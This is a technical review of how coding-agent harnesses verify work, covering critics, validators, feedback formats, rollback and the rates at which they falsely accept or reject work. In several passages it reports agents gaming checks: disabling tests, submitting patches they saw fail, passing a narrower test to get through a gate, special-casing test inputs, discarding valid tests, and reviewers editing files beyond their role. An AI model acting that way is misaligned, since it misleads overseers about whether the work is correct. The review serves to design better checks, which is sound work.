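Here *p* is the share of work that is already correct, *c* the share of errors the validator catches, and *r* the share of those the agent then fixes. For Leni this gives 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.75, or 1.5 points. If 45% of the work were wrong, as in the Terminal-Bench baseline, a validator with the same catch and repair rates would add almost 7 points. Equally good validators can therefore produce different gains in studies with different error rates.

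Dastidar also had the model that wrote the workbook do the comparison instead of the small trained model, and the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar takes this as support for an independent observer, but the difference is four tasks in single runs. The small model also had special training for the comparison, so its independence may not explain the difference. Dastidar acknowledges that the experiment did not test a general-purpose model that had neither written the workbook nor received this training.

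### What does "separate" mean?

A critic can be separate from the agent by starting with a fresh context, being a different model, or lacking permission to change the work. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, the critic differed from a self-checking agent in all three ways. It also had much more detailed instructions, which told it to look for the place where "a passing-LOOKING solution" would still be wrong. The experiment shows that the combination helped, but it can't show which part was responsible.

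An agent's earlier reasoning may bias it toward defending its work, which is the argument for reviewing in a fresh context. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 items with 150 planted errors. Ten of the items were code, and the others were tutorials and presentation scripts. Each reviewer was scored by F1, which combines the share of planted errors it finds with the share of its reports that are real errors. The model that had written the items scored 27.1% when it reviewed them in the same session and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that chance could easily explain. The new session also didn't see the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the earlier reasoning.

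Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), reported a clearer benefit from using a new session. Song then audited the records and saw that most of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that a model had produced them, so the run was left out. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) also describes the difference between a new session and a single same-session review as unresolved. *Cross-Context Review* did find that a new session beat a second review in the same session, so a harness that runs a second review should probably do it in a new session.

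The evidence for using a different model as the reviewer is mixed as well. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than a new session of Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the items according to Song's logs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than self-review. On Terminal-Bench in the harness study, the Qwen critic helped the two Qwen agents more than it helped the others, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a different developer's model made a better critic. The reviewer's ability and what it tests may matter more than who made it.

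Taking away write access mainly protects the agent's work. The Qwen critic had a shell in the agent's live sandbox, and the safeguard described in the study's appendix was an instruction never to change the deliverable. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, tested stronger safeguards by asking each reviewer five times to write to disposable repositories. Codex tried every time, and its read-only mode stopped every attempt. Claude Code, which had no writing tools, changed nothing. A reviewer may follow a request to edit files, so the harness should enforce the restriction rather than rely on an instruction. These tests don't show whether a read-only reviewer finds more errors or fewer.

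### How much should the critic see?

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* compared four designs for a critic with a fresh context. All four gave the critic the task, the agent's changes and access to the sandbox, and two also gave it the agent's full record of reasoning and commands. The instructions also varied. A "task-first" critic built its checklist from the requirements alone, while a "claim-guided" critic also listed everything the agent had claimed or assumed and tried to disprove it.

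| What the critic saw | How it chose its checks | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Task-first | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Changes | Claim-guided | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Changes and full record | Task-first | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Changes and full record | Claim-guided | +8.4 | +6.1 |

Giving the critic the full record of the agent's work helped on Terminal-Bench, where much of the work happens in the shell and may not show up in a list of changed files. It didn't help on SWE-bench, where the changed code is the whole result, and it led to worse ratings on the visual tasks. It also raised the critic's cost by 29–43%. The researchers recommend showing the critic only the task and the changes by default. Still, reading the record did no consistent harm, perhaps because reading another agent's reasoning biases a critic less than having produced it. This is weak evidence against the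 idea that a critic must never see the agent's reasoning.

The harness must also confirm that the reviewer receives everything it sends. Xu and Chen found that their software had been counting a review as complete whenever the reviewer replied with a verdict, even if the reviewer had received only 1% of the text.

### More rounds and more critics

If one review misses errors, the harness can repeat the cycle of review and repair, or it can have several critics examine the same version and send the agent all their objections together. The harness study tested both approaches on Terminal-Bench, using claim-guided critics that saw only the changes. The baseline for these runs was 56.8%.

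| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

The first review brought most of the gain. Four critics cost less than four rounds because the expensive agent revises its work only once. The differences among the larger settings are too small to rank them, and the average again combines opposite results. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

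The extra critics were all copies of one model, and copies tend to overlook the same things. In Song's experiment, the model that had written the items reviewed them twice, in new sessions, and found 42.7% of the planted errors in total. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised the total to 56.7%. The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair.

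### Why critics do badly on the errors that remain

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reports much worse results for critics, and it tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each of ten models reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones of the same requests. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Seven of the models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, while the other three, all from OpenAI, rejected 41–58% of the correct code. The reviewers' own tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 4–19% of pairs.

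The agents' checks in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* look far better than those of BOBA's reviewers. Youden's *J*, a common measure for comparing checks, is the share of wrong work a check rejects plus the share of correct work it accepts, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect check scores 1. On average, the terminal agents rejected 61% of wrong work and accepted 90% of correct work, which gives a *J* of about 0.5. No reviewer in BOBA scored above 0.15.

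These results don't show that agents check their own work better than others do, because the two groups were checking different kinds of code. The terminal agents were checking their first complete solutions, many of which had obvious faults. BOBA's reviewers saw only wrong code that its author had already tested and submitted as finished, so the easy errors were mostly gone. They are also mostly gone by the time a critic reviews code at the end of a task, which probably explains why the critics in the harness study removed only about a sixth of the failures on Terminal-Bench and a fifth on SWE-bench, despite having far more opportunity to run things.

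BOBA's reviewers judged code against a written request, but much of what the hidden tests check may be hard to infer from that request. A validator that has information the agent lacked, such as a test suite or the original COBOL program, is better placed to find errors than a second reader of the same request. Leni's validator had such information from the recalculated workbook. It raised no false alarms but still missed four out of five errors.

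### Training agents to check themselves better

Models can also learn to check their own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* measured how often agents miss their own errors, then trained three fairly small Qwen3.5 models to catch more of them. In each training example, the small model first produced a complete solution. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then took over in the same workspace, checked the solution, and repaired it if necessary. The small model learned only from GLM-5.2's part, and only from runs that ended in success.

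| Model | Before training | After training on GLM-5.2's checks and repairs | After training on GLM-5.2's full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 36.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 63.3% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 49.8% | 45.3% |

These are success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The last column comes from training on the same tasks, with GLM-5.2 doing all the work from the start. That method taught the models to check GLM-5.2's mistakes, which differ from their own. It also lowered their SWE-bench Verified scores by 6 to 26 points, whereas training on the checks and repairs changed those scores by between −2 and +4 points.

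Better checking accounts for only part of the improvement. On average, the trained models' first solutions were correct 5.5 points more often, and their later work added 7.2 points more than it did before training. The trained models spoiled a correct first solution in fewer than 2% of runs.

The gains of 10 to 17 points are larger than the average gain from any critic in the harness study, but the two aren't directly comparable because these models started from lower scores and learned from a much stronger model. They still finished well below GLM-5.2's 78.7%. The researchers didn't test whether the same training would help a frontier model, which may have no stronger model to learn from, or whether a critic would still find errors that the trained models miss.

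## What should the validator report to the agent?

The validator should report which check failed, the expected and actual results, whether the check ran properly, and which state the harness has restored. In the experiments so far, an accurate test mattered more than the format of the message, and weaker models gained the most from extra detail.

Agents miss many of their own errors, but they can often fix the ones they notice. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark where agents add features to a program in stages, agents noticed an earlier error in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

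### Which checks should run first?

*SWE-agent* (2024), an early coding agent, checked the syntax of every edit with a linter, a program that looks for mistakes in code without running it. If an edit made with its `edit` command introduced a serious error, such as wrong indentation, the harness rolled back that edit, reported the error to the agent with the surrounding lines, and prompted it to try again.

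With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of 300 bug-fixing tasks with the linter and 15.0% without it, a difference of nine tasks. At least one edit failed in 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark, and the chance of eventually making a successful edit fell from 90.5% to 57.2% after a single failure. Today's models make fewer syntax errors, so they would probably gain less, but the check takes almost no compute.

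A modern validator can add slower checks after the syntax check. The times below are rough:

| Check | Time | An error it could find in the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Under a second | `prices.py` has an unclosed bracket |
| Types | Seconds | The checkout page passes text to a function that needs a number |
| Build | Seconds to minutes | The list of dependencies omits the currency library |
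| Tests | Minutes | The invoice total is wrong |
| Running the program | Minutes | The checkout page has no "Pay" button |
| Critic's review | Minutes, plus model fees | The agent also rewrote the login page, which nobody requested |

The validator should stop after the first stage that fails. If `prices.py` has a syntax error, every test that imports it will crash, so running the tests would give the agent dozens of errors with one cause.

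A short calculation shows when a cheap check should go first. Let *c* be the cost of a check and *q* the share of attempts it rejects. If checks A and B are independent, running A first costs *c*_A + (1 − *q*_A)*c*_B on average, and running B first costs *c*_B + (1 − *q*_B)*c*_A. A should therefore go first when

*c*_A / *q*_A < *c*_B / *q*_B

Suppose a type check takes 5 seconds and rejects 10% of attempts, while the test suite takes 120 seconds and rejects 40%. The type check takes 50 seconds per rejected attempt and the test suite takes 300, so the type check should go first even though it rejects fewer attempts.

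A critic runs last because it is expensive and its objections may be wrong. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* calls review by a model an "inferential" check, as opposed to a "computational" one such as static analysis. OpenAI's *Build iterative repair loops with Codex* (2026) describes a loop that repairs outdated notebooks (documents that mix text with runnable code). The loop runs each notebook, then gives the result to a model acting as judge. A notebook must run without crashing to pass, and the judge can still reject it after that.

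A harness can also test the critic's objections. *Crustify* (2026), a system that generates Rust interfaces to existing code, accepts certain findings from its reviewers only if the reviewers can reproduce the problem by running the code, so the agent gets a failing example.

### Three reports of one bug

Suppose the discount code SAVE10 takes $10 off an order. The shop should subtract the discount before adding tax, but the agent's code subtracts it afterwards. For a $100 item with 20% tax, the correct total is $108, but the agent's code gives $110.

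The shortest possible report is `FAIL`. The agent then knows it has to keep working but not where to look, and its own tests may all have passed.

A raw log probably contains both totals, but the agent has to find them. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that output from one long test suite could take up 30,000 tokens of context in an early version of its system.

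A structured record puts the same information in a few lines:

```
verdict:         fail (the test ran to completion)
stage:           tests (syntax, types and build passed)
failed check:    test_fixed_discount
command:         pytest tests/test_invoices.py::test_fixed_discount
input:           one item at $100.00, 20% tax, code SAVE10
expected:        total $108.00
observed:        total $110.00
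also failing:    2 tests with the same error
state restored:  commit 3f9a2c1, before the discount codes
full log:        /reports/attempt-1.log
```

The expected and observed totals are the most useful lines here because the $2 difference between them equals the tax on the discount, which points to the mistake. The command lets the agent repeat the test if it has access to it. The report includes the restored state because the agent may remember discarded edits. The log is outside the workspace so that it survives the rollback.

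Different kinds of checks need different report fields. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), which tests web applications in a browser, also lists the steps completed before a failure. In its example, the tester opened the login page and filled in the email and password, but found no submit button. OpenAI's notebook loop records each check's name, result, severity, evidence and feedback, and lists what remains to be fixed.

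The validator also needs a rule for shortening long logs. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) keeps the first and last 5,000 characters of a long output, and OpenAI's loop keeps only the last 1,200. Cutting by position can remove the lines that explain the failure, since a compiler's first error often explains the rest, while a test runner usually prints its summary at the end. *WatchPoint* (2026) instead filters by content, removing repeated errors and the test tool's internal messages. This typically leaves 5 to 15 lines per failing test, and *WatchPoint* then cuts the result to 3,000 characters.

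An agent that can search the full log depends less on a perfect summary. Anthropic recommends printing a few lines, saving the rest to a file, and putting ERROR and the reason on the same line so that one search finds both. *LogDx-CI* (2026), a benchmark of tools that shorten logs, found that the range in quality across the tools shrank about sevenfold when the model could look things up itself.

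### How much does more detail help?

García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, varied how much feedback agents received. The agents wrote control programs for simulated equipment, such as a pump that fills a tank, and hidden tests graded the programs. Each of seven models attempted five tasks three times under four conditions. The table shows how many of the 15 runs passed:

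| Model | One submission, no testing tools | One submission after the agent's own tests | Repeated submissions, pass or fail only | Repeated submissions, detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
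| All (of 105) | 37 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

The last two conditions best isolate the effect of detailed errors, because both allowed repeated submissions. Detailed errors added 8 passes out of 105. The Qwen models gained 10 and the GPT models lost 2, although GPT-5.4 already had a perfect score and couldn't improve. A strong model can probably work out much of the missing detail by running the program itself. The smallest model failed every time, even with detailed errors.

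These numbers are small. García-Carrasco and colleagues estimate that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about seven passes per model, and no model gained that much from the added detail. The benefit of reporting only the verdict is also uncertain, because it came with extra submissions.

*Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (2026) reports a much larger gain. Claude Code solved 38.6% of 511 hardware-design tasks without feedback, and 84.0% after reading the test log and revising its work once. The experiment didn't test feedback that gave only a pass or fail verdict, so it can't show how much of the gain came from learning that the work had failed and how much from learning why. With the log, Claude Code fixed about 74% of its failures overall, but only about 60% of those caused by the tools or the simulator, where the log could be misleading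 or empty.

Once the agent has the details of a failure, their layout seems to matter little. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave models identical faulty programs with either every raw error or a structured report of at most two failures. Models given raw errors made 83 repairs and broke 3 correct programs, while those given structured reports made 80 repairs and broke none. In 465 direct comparisons, each format did better 6 times and the other 453 were ties.

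Many of those ties were inevitable, because in 213 cases the program passed the visible tests and the model received no report. The raw errors were also short, averaging about 178 tokens per case, compared with 202 for the structured reports. The experiment therefore shows that structure adds little to a short error message, but it did not test whether structure helps when the error is somewhere in 30,000 tokens.

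Adding a suggested fix can do harm. Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, repeated an earlier experiment, *FeedbackEval* (2025), on 394 Python repair tasks with two older models:

| Feedback | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Test output | 60.4% | 66.6% |
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Linter warnings | 54.1% | 55.9% |
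| Advice written by GPT-4o mini | 50.2% | 56.0% |

Agents given advice from a weaker model did worse than agents told only that their attempt had failed. Current models might be better at ignoring bad advice. Even so, a validator should generally report what it observed and let the agent choose the repair, particularly if the agent is the stronger model.

### One failure at a time, or all of them?

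The validator should normally stop at the first failing stage but report every distinct failure within it. For example, if the web shop has four unrelated bugs, the harness allows three attempts, and each report mentions only one bug, the agent is never told about the fourth.

Rollback makes complete reports more important. A new attempt starts without the repairs from the discarded one, so the agent can easily repeat a mistake it had already fixed. The harness should therefore keep earlier failures in the report until the work passes.

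Selecting only the most serious failures is also risky. Liang and colleagues' structured reports put security failures first. In one task, the agent using them produced a secure program that no longer deleted nested files correctly, while the agent that saw all the raw errors produced one that was both secure and correct. On another benchmark in the same study, showing the agent one randomly chosen error worked as well as showing it all of them, but only about a fifth of the programs there failed a visible test, so this is weak evidence that one error is enough.

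### Should the agent see the tests?

Tests also describe the task precisely, so showing them to the agent before it starts can prevent errors. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, this raised the share of programs that passed separate hidden tests by 19.3 percentage points on average. It helped in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, and hurt in two.

An agent that sees the tests can satisfy them without solving the whole problem. Among programs that passed every visible test, 18.8% of those written with the tests in view failed the hidden tests, compared with 5.6% of those written without them. The two groups aren't quite comparable, because far fewer programs passed when written without the tests, and those probably solved easier problems.

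Even when the test files are hidden, detailed failure reports gradually reveal their contents. The record above includes one input and its correct answer, so an agent could add a special case that returns $108 for exactly that order. To guard against this, a harness can divide its tests into two groups. It reports failures from one group in detail and runs the other only at the end, without using the results to guide further repairs.

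### When a check could not run

A test can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. If the web shop's test database is down, every invoice test fails with a connection error. An agent that receives only `FAIL` may change correct code, and a harness that treats the error as a rejection will discard good work.

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that reports "pass", "hard_fail" or "inconclusive", along with the reason. A missing dependency or a broken test environment doesn't show whether the code works, so the harness neither accepts the work nor counts the error as evidence against it.

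The validator can't make this distinction from the exit code, because a crash can have either cause. In one run, the agent's change to Django made the program call itself repeatedly until Python stopped it with a `RecursionError`. The agent's code caused the test to crash, so this was a real failure. The error helped the agent find the faulty line, and its next version passed.

ExecCritic uses two agents. One writes a test from the bug report without seeing any attempted repair. The harness accepts the test only if it runs and fails on the original code, then freezes it. The other agent repairs the code and may revise its patch up to five times. It can't open the test file, but it receives a record of at most 6,000 characters with the status, the command, the names of the failed tests and the end of the output. It also receives a message that its previous patch is still in the workspace and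 that the test may be wrong. It can submit its work even if the test fails.

In another run, the agent had to fix how Sphinx, a documentation tool, displays a parameter with the type `dict(str, str)`. It first edited the wrong part of the program. The test output showed the expected text, `name (dict(str, str))`, next to the actual text, `str) name (dict(str,)`. After two rounds of feedback, the agent had found and fixed the code that split the text in the wrong place.

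Tao and colleagues also changed the source of the tests but kept the same kind of report. Both repair agents were versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. A test counts as valid here if it fails on the original code and passes on the official fix.

| Who wrote the test | Valid tests | Bugs fixed by the untrained agent | Bugs fixed by the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
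| Qwen trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The projects' own contributors (the official tests) | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Reports based on mostly invalid tests did more harm than good. Better tests helped, with the same repair agent and form of feedback. The gains also came partly from extra computation, since the versions with tests had more chances to revise.

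GPT-5.6 also improved with its own tests, from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, its own tests raised its score only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the official tests raised it to 73.4%. Pro tasks usually require several behaviors to change, and a test of one behavior may miss the others. None of these comparisons measures the benefit of the "inconclusive" status.

### Stopping an agent that ignores the report

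An agent can see a clear failure and submit its work anyway. *XFlow* (Li, Peng et al., 2026) describes a run in which an agent was fixing the length limit on a Django login form. The agent found the right place in the code but stored the limit as text instead of a number. It ran the tests, saw them fail, and submitted the patch.

XFlow adds a gate that reads the agent's commands and their results, and allows a submission only after a passing local test. In the same task, the gate rejected the first patch and sent back an instruction to keep revising. The agent then stored the limit as a number, passed a test and submitted a correct fix. A short refusal was enough because the agent already had the test output.

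With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, XFlow raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 77.4% to 79.8%, a gain of 12 tasks out of 500 that could easily be due to chance. The gate also lets the agent choose the test. In the Django example, the agent passed a narrower test than the one it had failed. A stricter gate would rerun the failed test.

### Spotify's verification loop

Spotify uses many of these ideas in agents that update thousands of software components without direct supervision. Its December 2025 post *Background Coding Agents* describes a single verification tool that the agent can call at any time. The tool chooses which checks to run based on the project's contents. For example, it runs the checks for Maven, a build system for Java, if it finds a `pom.xml` file. The agent has no information about which checks will run or how they work.

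Many of the checks return only the most relevant error messages, or a very short message if everything passes, so the agent doesn't have to use context to work out how to run each build system or read its output. The harness also runs every relevant check before the agent can open a pull request. If one fails, the agent can't open the pull request and the user gets an error message.

After the other checks, a language model judge compares the changes with the original request, because some agents went beyond their instructions by reorganizing code or disabling unreliable tests. Ordinary tests are poor at catching such changes because a program can still pass them all, and disabling a test makes passing easier.

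Across thousands of sessions, the judge rejected about a quarter, and the agent corrected its work in half of those. Roughly one session in eight therefore ended with an objection that the agent hadn't resolved. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge's accuracy, so nobody knows how many of those objections were right.

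## What happens when the validator is wrong?

A validator can make two kinds of mistake, and rollback makes both more serious. After a false rejection, the harness deletes correct work and restores the earlier checkpoint, which usually wastes time. After a false acceptance, faulty work becomes the new known-good state that later rollbacks return to, so a defect can stay in the project indefinitely. False acceptances become more common as tasks get harder.

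### What each mistake does in the loop

Suppose the web shop's agent applies the SAVE10 discount correctly and gets a total of $108, but the test expects $110 because its author subtracted the discount after tax. The validator wrongly rejects the code, and the harness deletes it and reports $110 as the expected total. If the agent trusts the report, its next attempt will repeat the test's mistake, and the validator will wrongly accept it.

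Agents can often recover from a false rejection if they are free to doubt it. *CP-Agent* (2026), a paper on a system for competitive programming, examined 19 cases in which generated tests had failed correct code, continuing each case with and without those tests. Fourteen succeeded both ways and five failed both ways, so the bad tests never prevented a solution, but they added 5.64 steps on average in the 14 successes. The agent had a second source of feedback and could decide that the tests were wrong. An agent can't overrule a false rejection if the harness rolls back its work automatically.

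The damage from a false acceptance appears later. If no test covers discounts, the validator accepts the code that gives $110, and the agent builds loyalty points on top of it. When the loyalty points fail a check, the harness restores a checkpoint that still contains the discount bug. If somebody has since written a test from the shop's current output, that test checks for $110, so the harness will reject a later attempt that fixes the discount.

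*FeatureArc* suggests that an agent's own passing tests are less reliable when the starting code is faulty. When agents finished a stage with their own tests passing, the work passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time. If the previous stage had failed, the figure was 24.5%. Some of the gap may exist because hard projects fail at several stages.

### How much of the accepted work is faulty?

The earlier calculation of what retries achieve assumed that the validator never rejects correct work. To include false rejections, let *s* be the chance that correct work passes. As before, *p* is the chance that an attempt is correct, and *f* (called *g* earlier) is the chance that faulty work passes. Each attempt then has four possible outcomes:

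| | Validator accepts | Validator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt is correct | *ps* | *p*(1 − *s*) |
| Attempt is faulty | (1 − *p*)*f* | (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) |

The harness retries after every rejection, so only the outcomes in the "accepts" column leave the loop. If the attempts are independent and the three chances stay the same, then

share of accepted work that is faulty = (1 − *p*)*f* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

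The average number of attempts is 1 divided by the same denominator. With *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.10, this gives:

| Chance that an attempt is correct | Accepted work that is faulty | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 29.6% | 3.7 |
| 5% | 66.7% | 7.0 |

In the last row, 50 of 1,000 attempts are correct, and the validator accepts about 48 of them. It catches 90% of the 950 faulty attempts but accepts the other 95, so it accepts about twice as many faulty attempts as correct ones.

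Dividing the two accepted outcomes shows which mistake matters more:

faulty ÷ correct = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*f* / *s*)

Halving *f* halves this ratio. Raising *s* from 0.95 to 1 lowers it by only 5%, although it also saves some attempts. A harness that retries until something passes should therefore use a strict validator, as long as it can run the extra attempts.

*AgentProofBench* (2026) reports measured values for two kinds of validator on tasks where agents operate websites. The first is a program that a model wrote to check the result, and the second is a model that judged each result directly. The last three columns are calculated from those values using the formulas above.

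| Validator | Correct work accepted | Faulty work accepted | Faulty share if *p* = 50% | Faulty share if *p* = 5% | Attempts if *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 77.8% | 3.5% | 4% | 46% | 13.9 |
| Model's judgment | 98.6% | 31.7% | 24% | 86% | 2.9 |

The programs are much safer, but they would delete more than a fifth of the correct attempts. The measurements come from only 36 tasks, and the rates for coding tasks could be quite different.

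### Why retrying is riskier than the formula suggests

The formula assumes that every task has the same *p*, but real tasks vary. Suppose half the tasks have a *p* of 95% and the other half, the hard tasks, have a *p* of 5%, so the average is still 50%. If the harness retries every task until the validator accepts something, about 34% of the accepted work is faulty, compared with 9.5% when every task has a *p* of 50%. Nearly all the faulty work comes from the hard tasks. A limit of three attempts lowers the faulty share to about 18%, because the harness hands most of the hard tasks to a person.

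The agent also learns from each rejection. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026) point out in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* that a verifier that is reliable on isolated queries can still accumulate false acceptances when a generator adapts to its answers. This means *f* can rise from one attempt to the next.

Hegazy and colleagues propose a stopping rule that keeps the expected share of false acceptances below a chosen level. It compares the verifier's recent scores with those from earlier, labeled runs and accepts a proposal only when the scores look enough like those of correct work. The generator can adapt in any way, but the new run has to come from the same distribution as the labeled ones. They tested the rule on simulated data and protein design. A coding harness would need a set of thoroughly checked past runs and a graded score, because a bare pass or fail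 carries little information.

### How defects build up

A long task may pass through dozens of accepted checkpoints. If each one has a 2% chance of adding a hidden defect, and these chances are independent, the chance that 50 in a row are all sound is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The finished project therefore has a 64% chance of containing at least one hidden defect, and contains one on average. A rate of 2% is not pessimistic, since an agent that gets each piece of work right about 84% of the time would produce it with the validator from the first table. For a 90% chance that all 50 checkpoints are sound, the rate would have to be about 0.2%.

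*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes the same danger in a formal model of agent harnesses, where an agent can commit to a wrong step before anything reveals the error. In this model, without feedback on correctness, the number of model calls needed for a reliable result grows faster than the number of steps.

Defects may not be independent. If a single misunderstanding causes many of them, they cluster in fewer projects, so more than 36% of projects have no defects but the others have several each. Defects can also cause further defects, as the *FeatureArc* results suggest, and the risk then rises as the project grows.

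*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested agents on 69 tasks, each with 5 to 15 dependent steps. Each step starts from whatever code the agent left behind, whether or not the previous step passed, so the setup resembles a loop whose validator accepts everything. Models often passed individual steps, but the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step correctly in only 18.5% of runs. Tasks averaged 8.3 steps, so a success rate of about 82% per step would produce roughly this result if each step's outcome were independent of the others.

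### When the agent and the validator make the same mistake

A validator that catches 90% of faults in general may catch far fewer of a particular agent's faults. If the agent and the validator misread the specification in the same way, the faulty work passes. Adding a second validator helps less than expected because it can misread the specification in that way too.

The classic evidence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. It tested the idea that separately written programs fail independently, which would make a majority vote among them very reliable. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

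The programs were very good, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Some advocates of voting disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

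*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents as the programmers. Five agent systems produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points, but the task required the smallest circle that contains them, which is often different.

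Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Correlated errors reduce the benefit of a second opinion but don't eliminate it.

The loss is easy to calculate for two critics. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the chances that each accepts faulty work, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard formula for the chance that both accept it:

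*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

If two critics each accept 10% of faulty work and their errors are independent, both accept 1% of it. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, both accept 3.25%, and if their errors are identical, both accept 10%.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims, and measured a correlation of about 0.25 between their answers. They also tested whether pairing models from different developers' families reduces shared errors, using classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as whether the two models were related. The claims were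 short and factual, so these figures may not carry over to code review.

Larger panels run into the same limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how many independent judges a panel of *k* correlated ones is worth, with the formula

effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For nine models with *φ* = 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items.

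The correlation is likely to be strongest when the agent writes the tests for its own code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) describes how faulty code becomes part of the context the model uses to write its tests, so the tests can repeat the fault. Most failures of *TDD-Agent* (2026), a system that develops tests and code together, were of this kind, with the program passing the generated tests but failing the repository's own. In less than 10% of failures, the agent "fixed" correct code to satisfy a wrong test or discarded a valid test to keep wrong code.

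*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that having a second agent write the tests reduces the problem only if that agent doesn't pick up the first one's interpretation of the request, for example by reading its code or explanation. The second agent should therefore write the tests from the original request, ideally before any code exists.

### How often are tests wrong?

Tests written by experienced programmers are wrong surprisingly often. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks and tests come from real software projects. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents then examined each flagged task and its code, and a researcher made the final judgment, which found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and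 found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

Some of these tasks had overly strict tests, which required details that were not in the request and so rejected correct solutions. According to OpenAI, these tests were too strict because programmers wrote them to confirm one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. Other tasks had tests with low coverage, which accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. The remaining tasks had misleading or incomplete instructions, which can cause a false rejection even when the test is reasonable.

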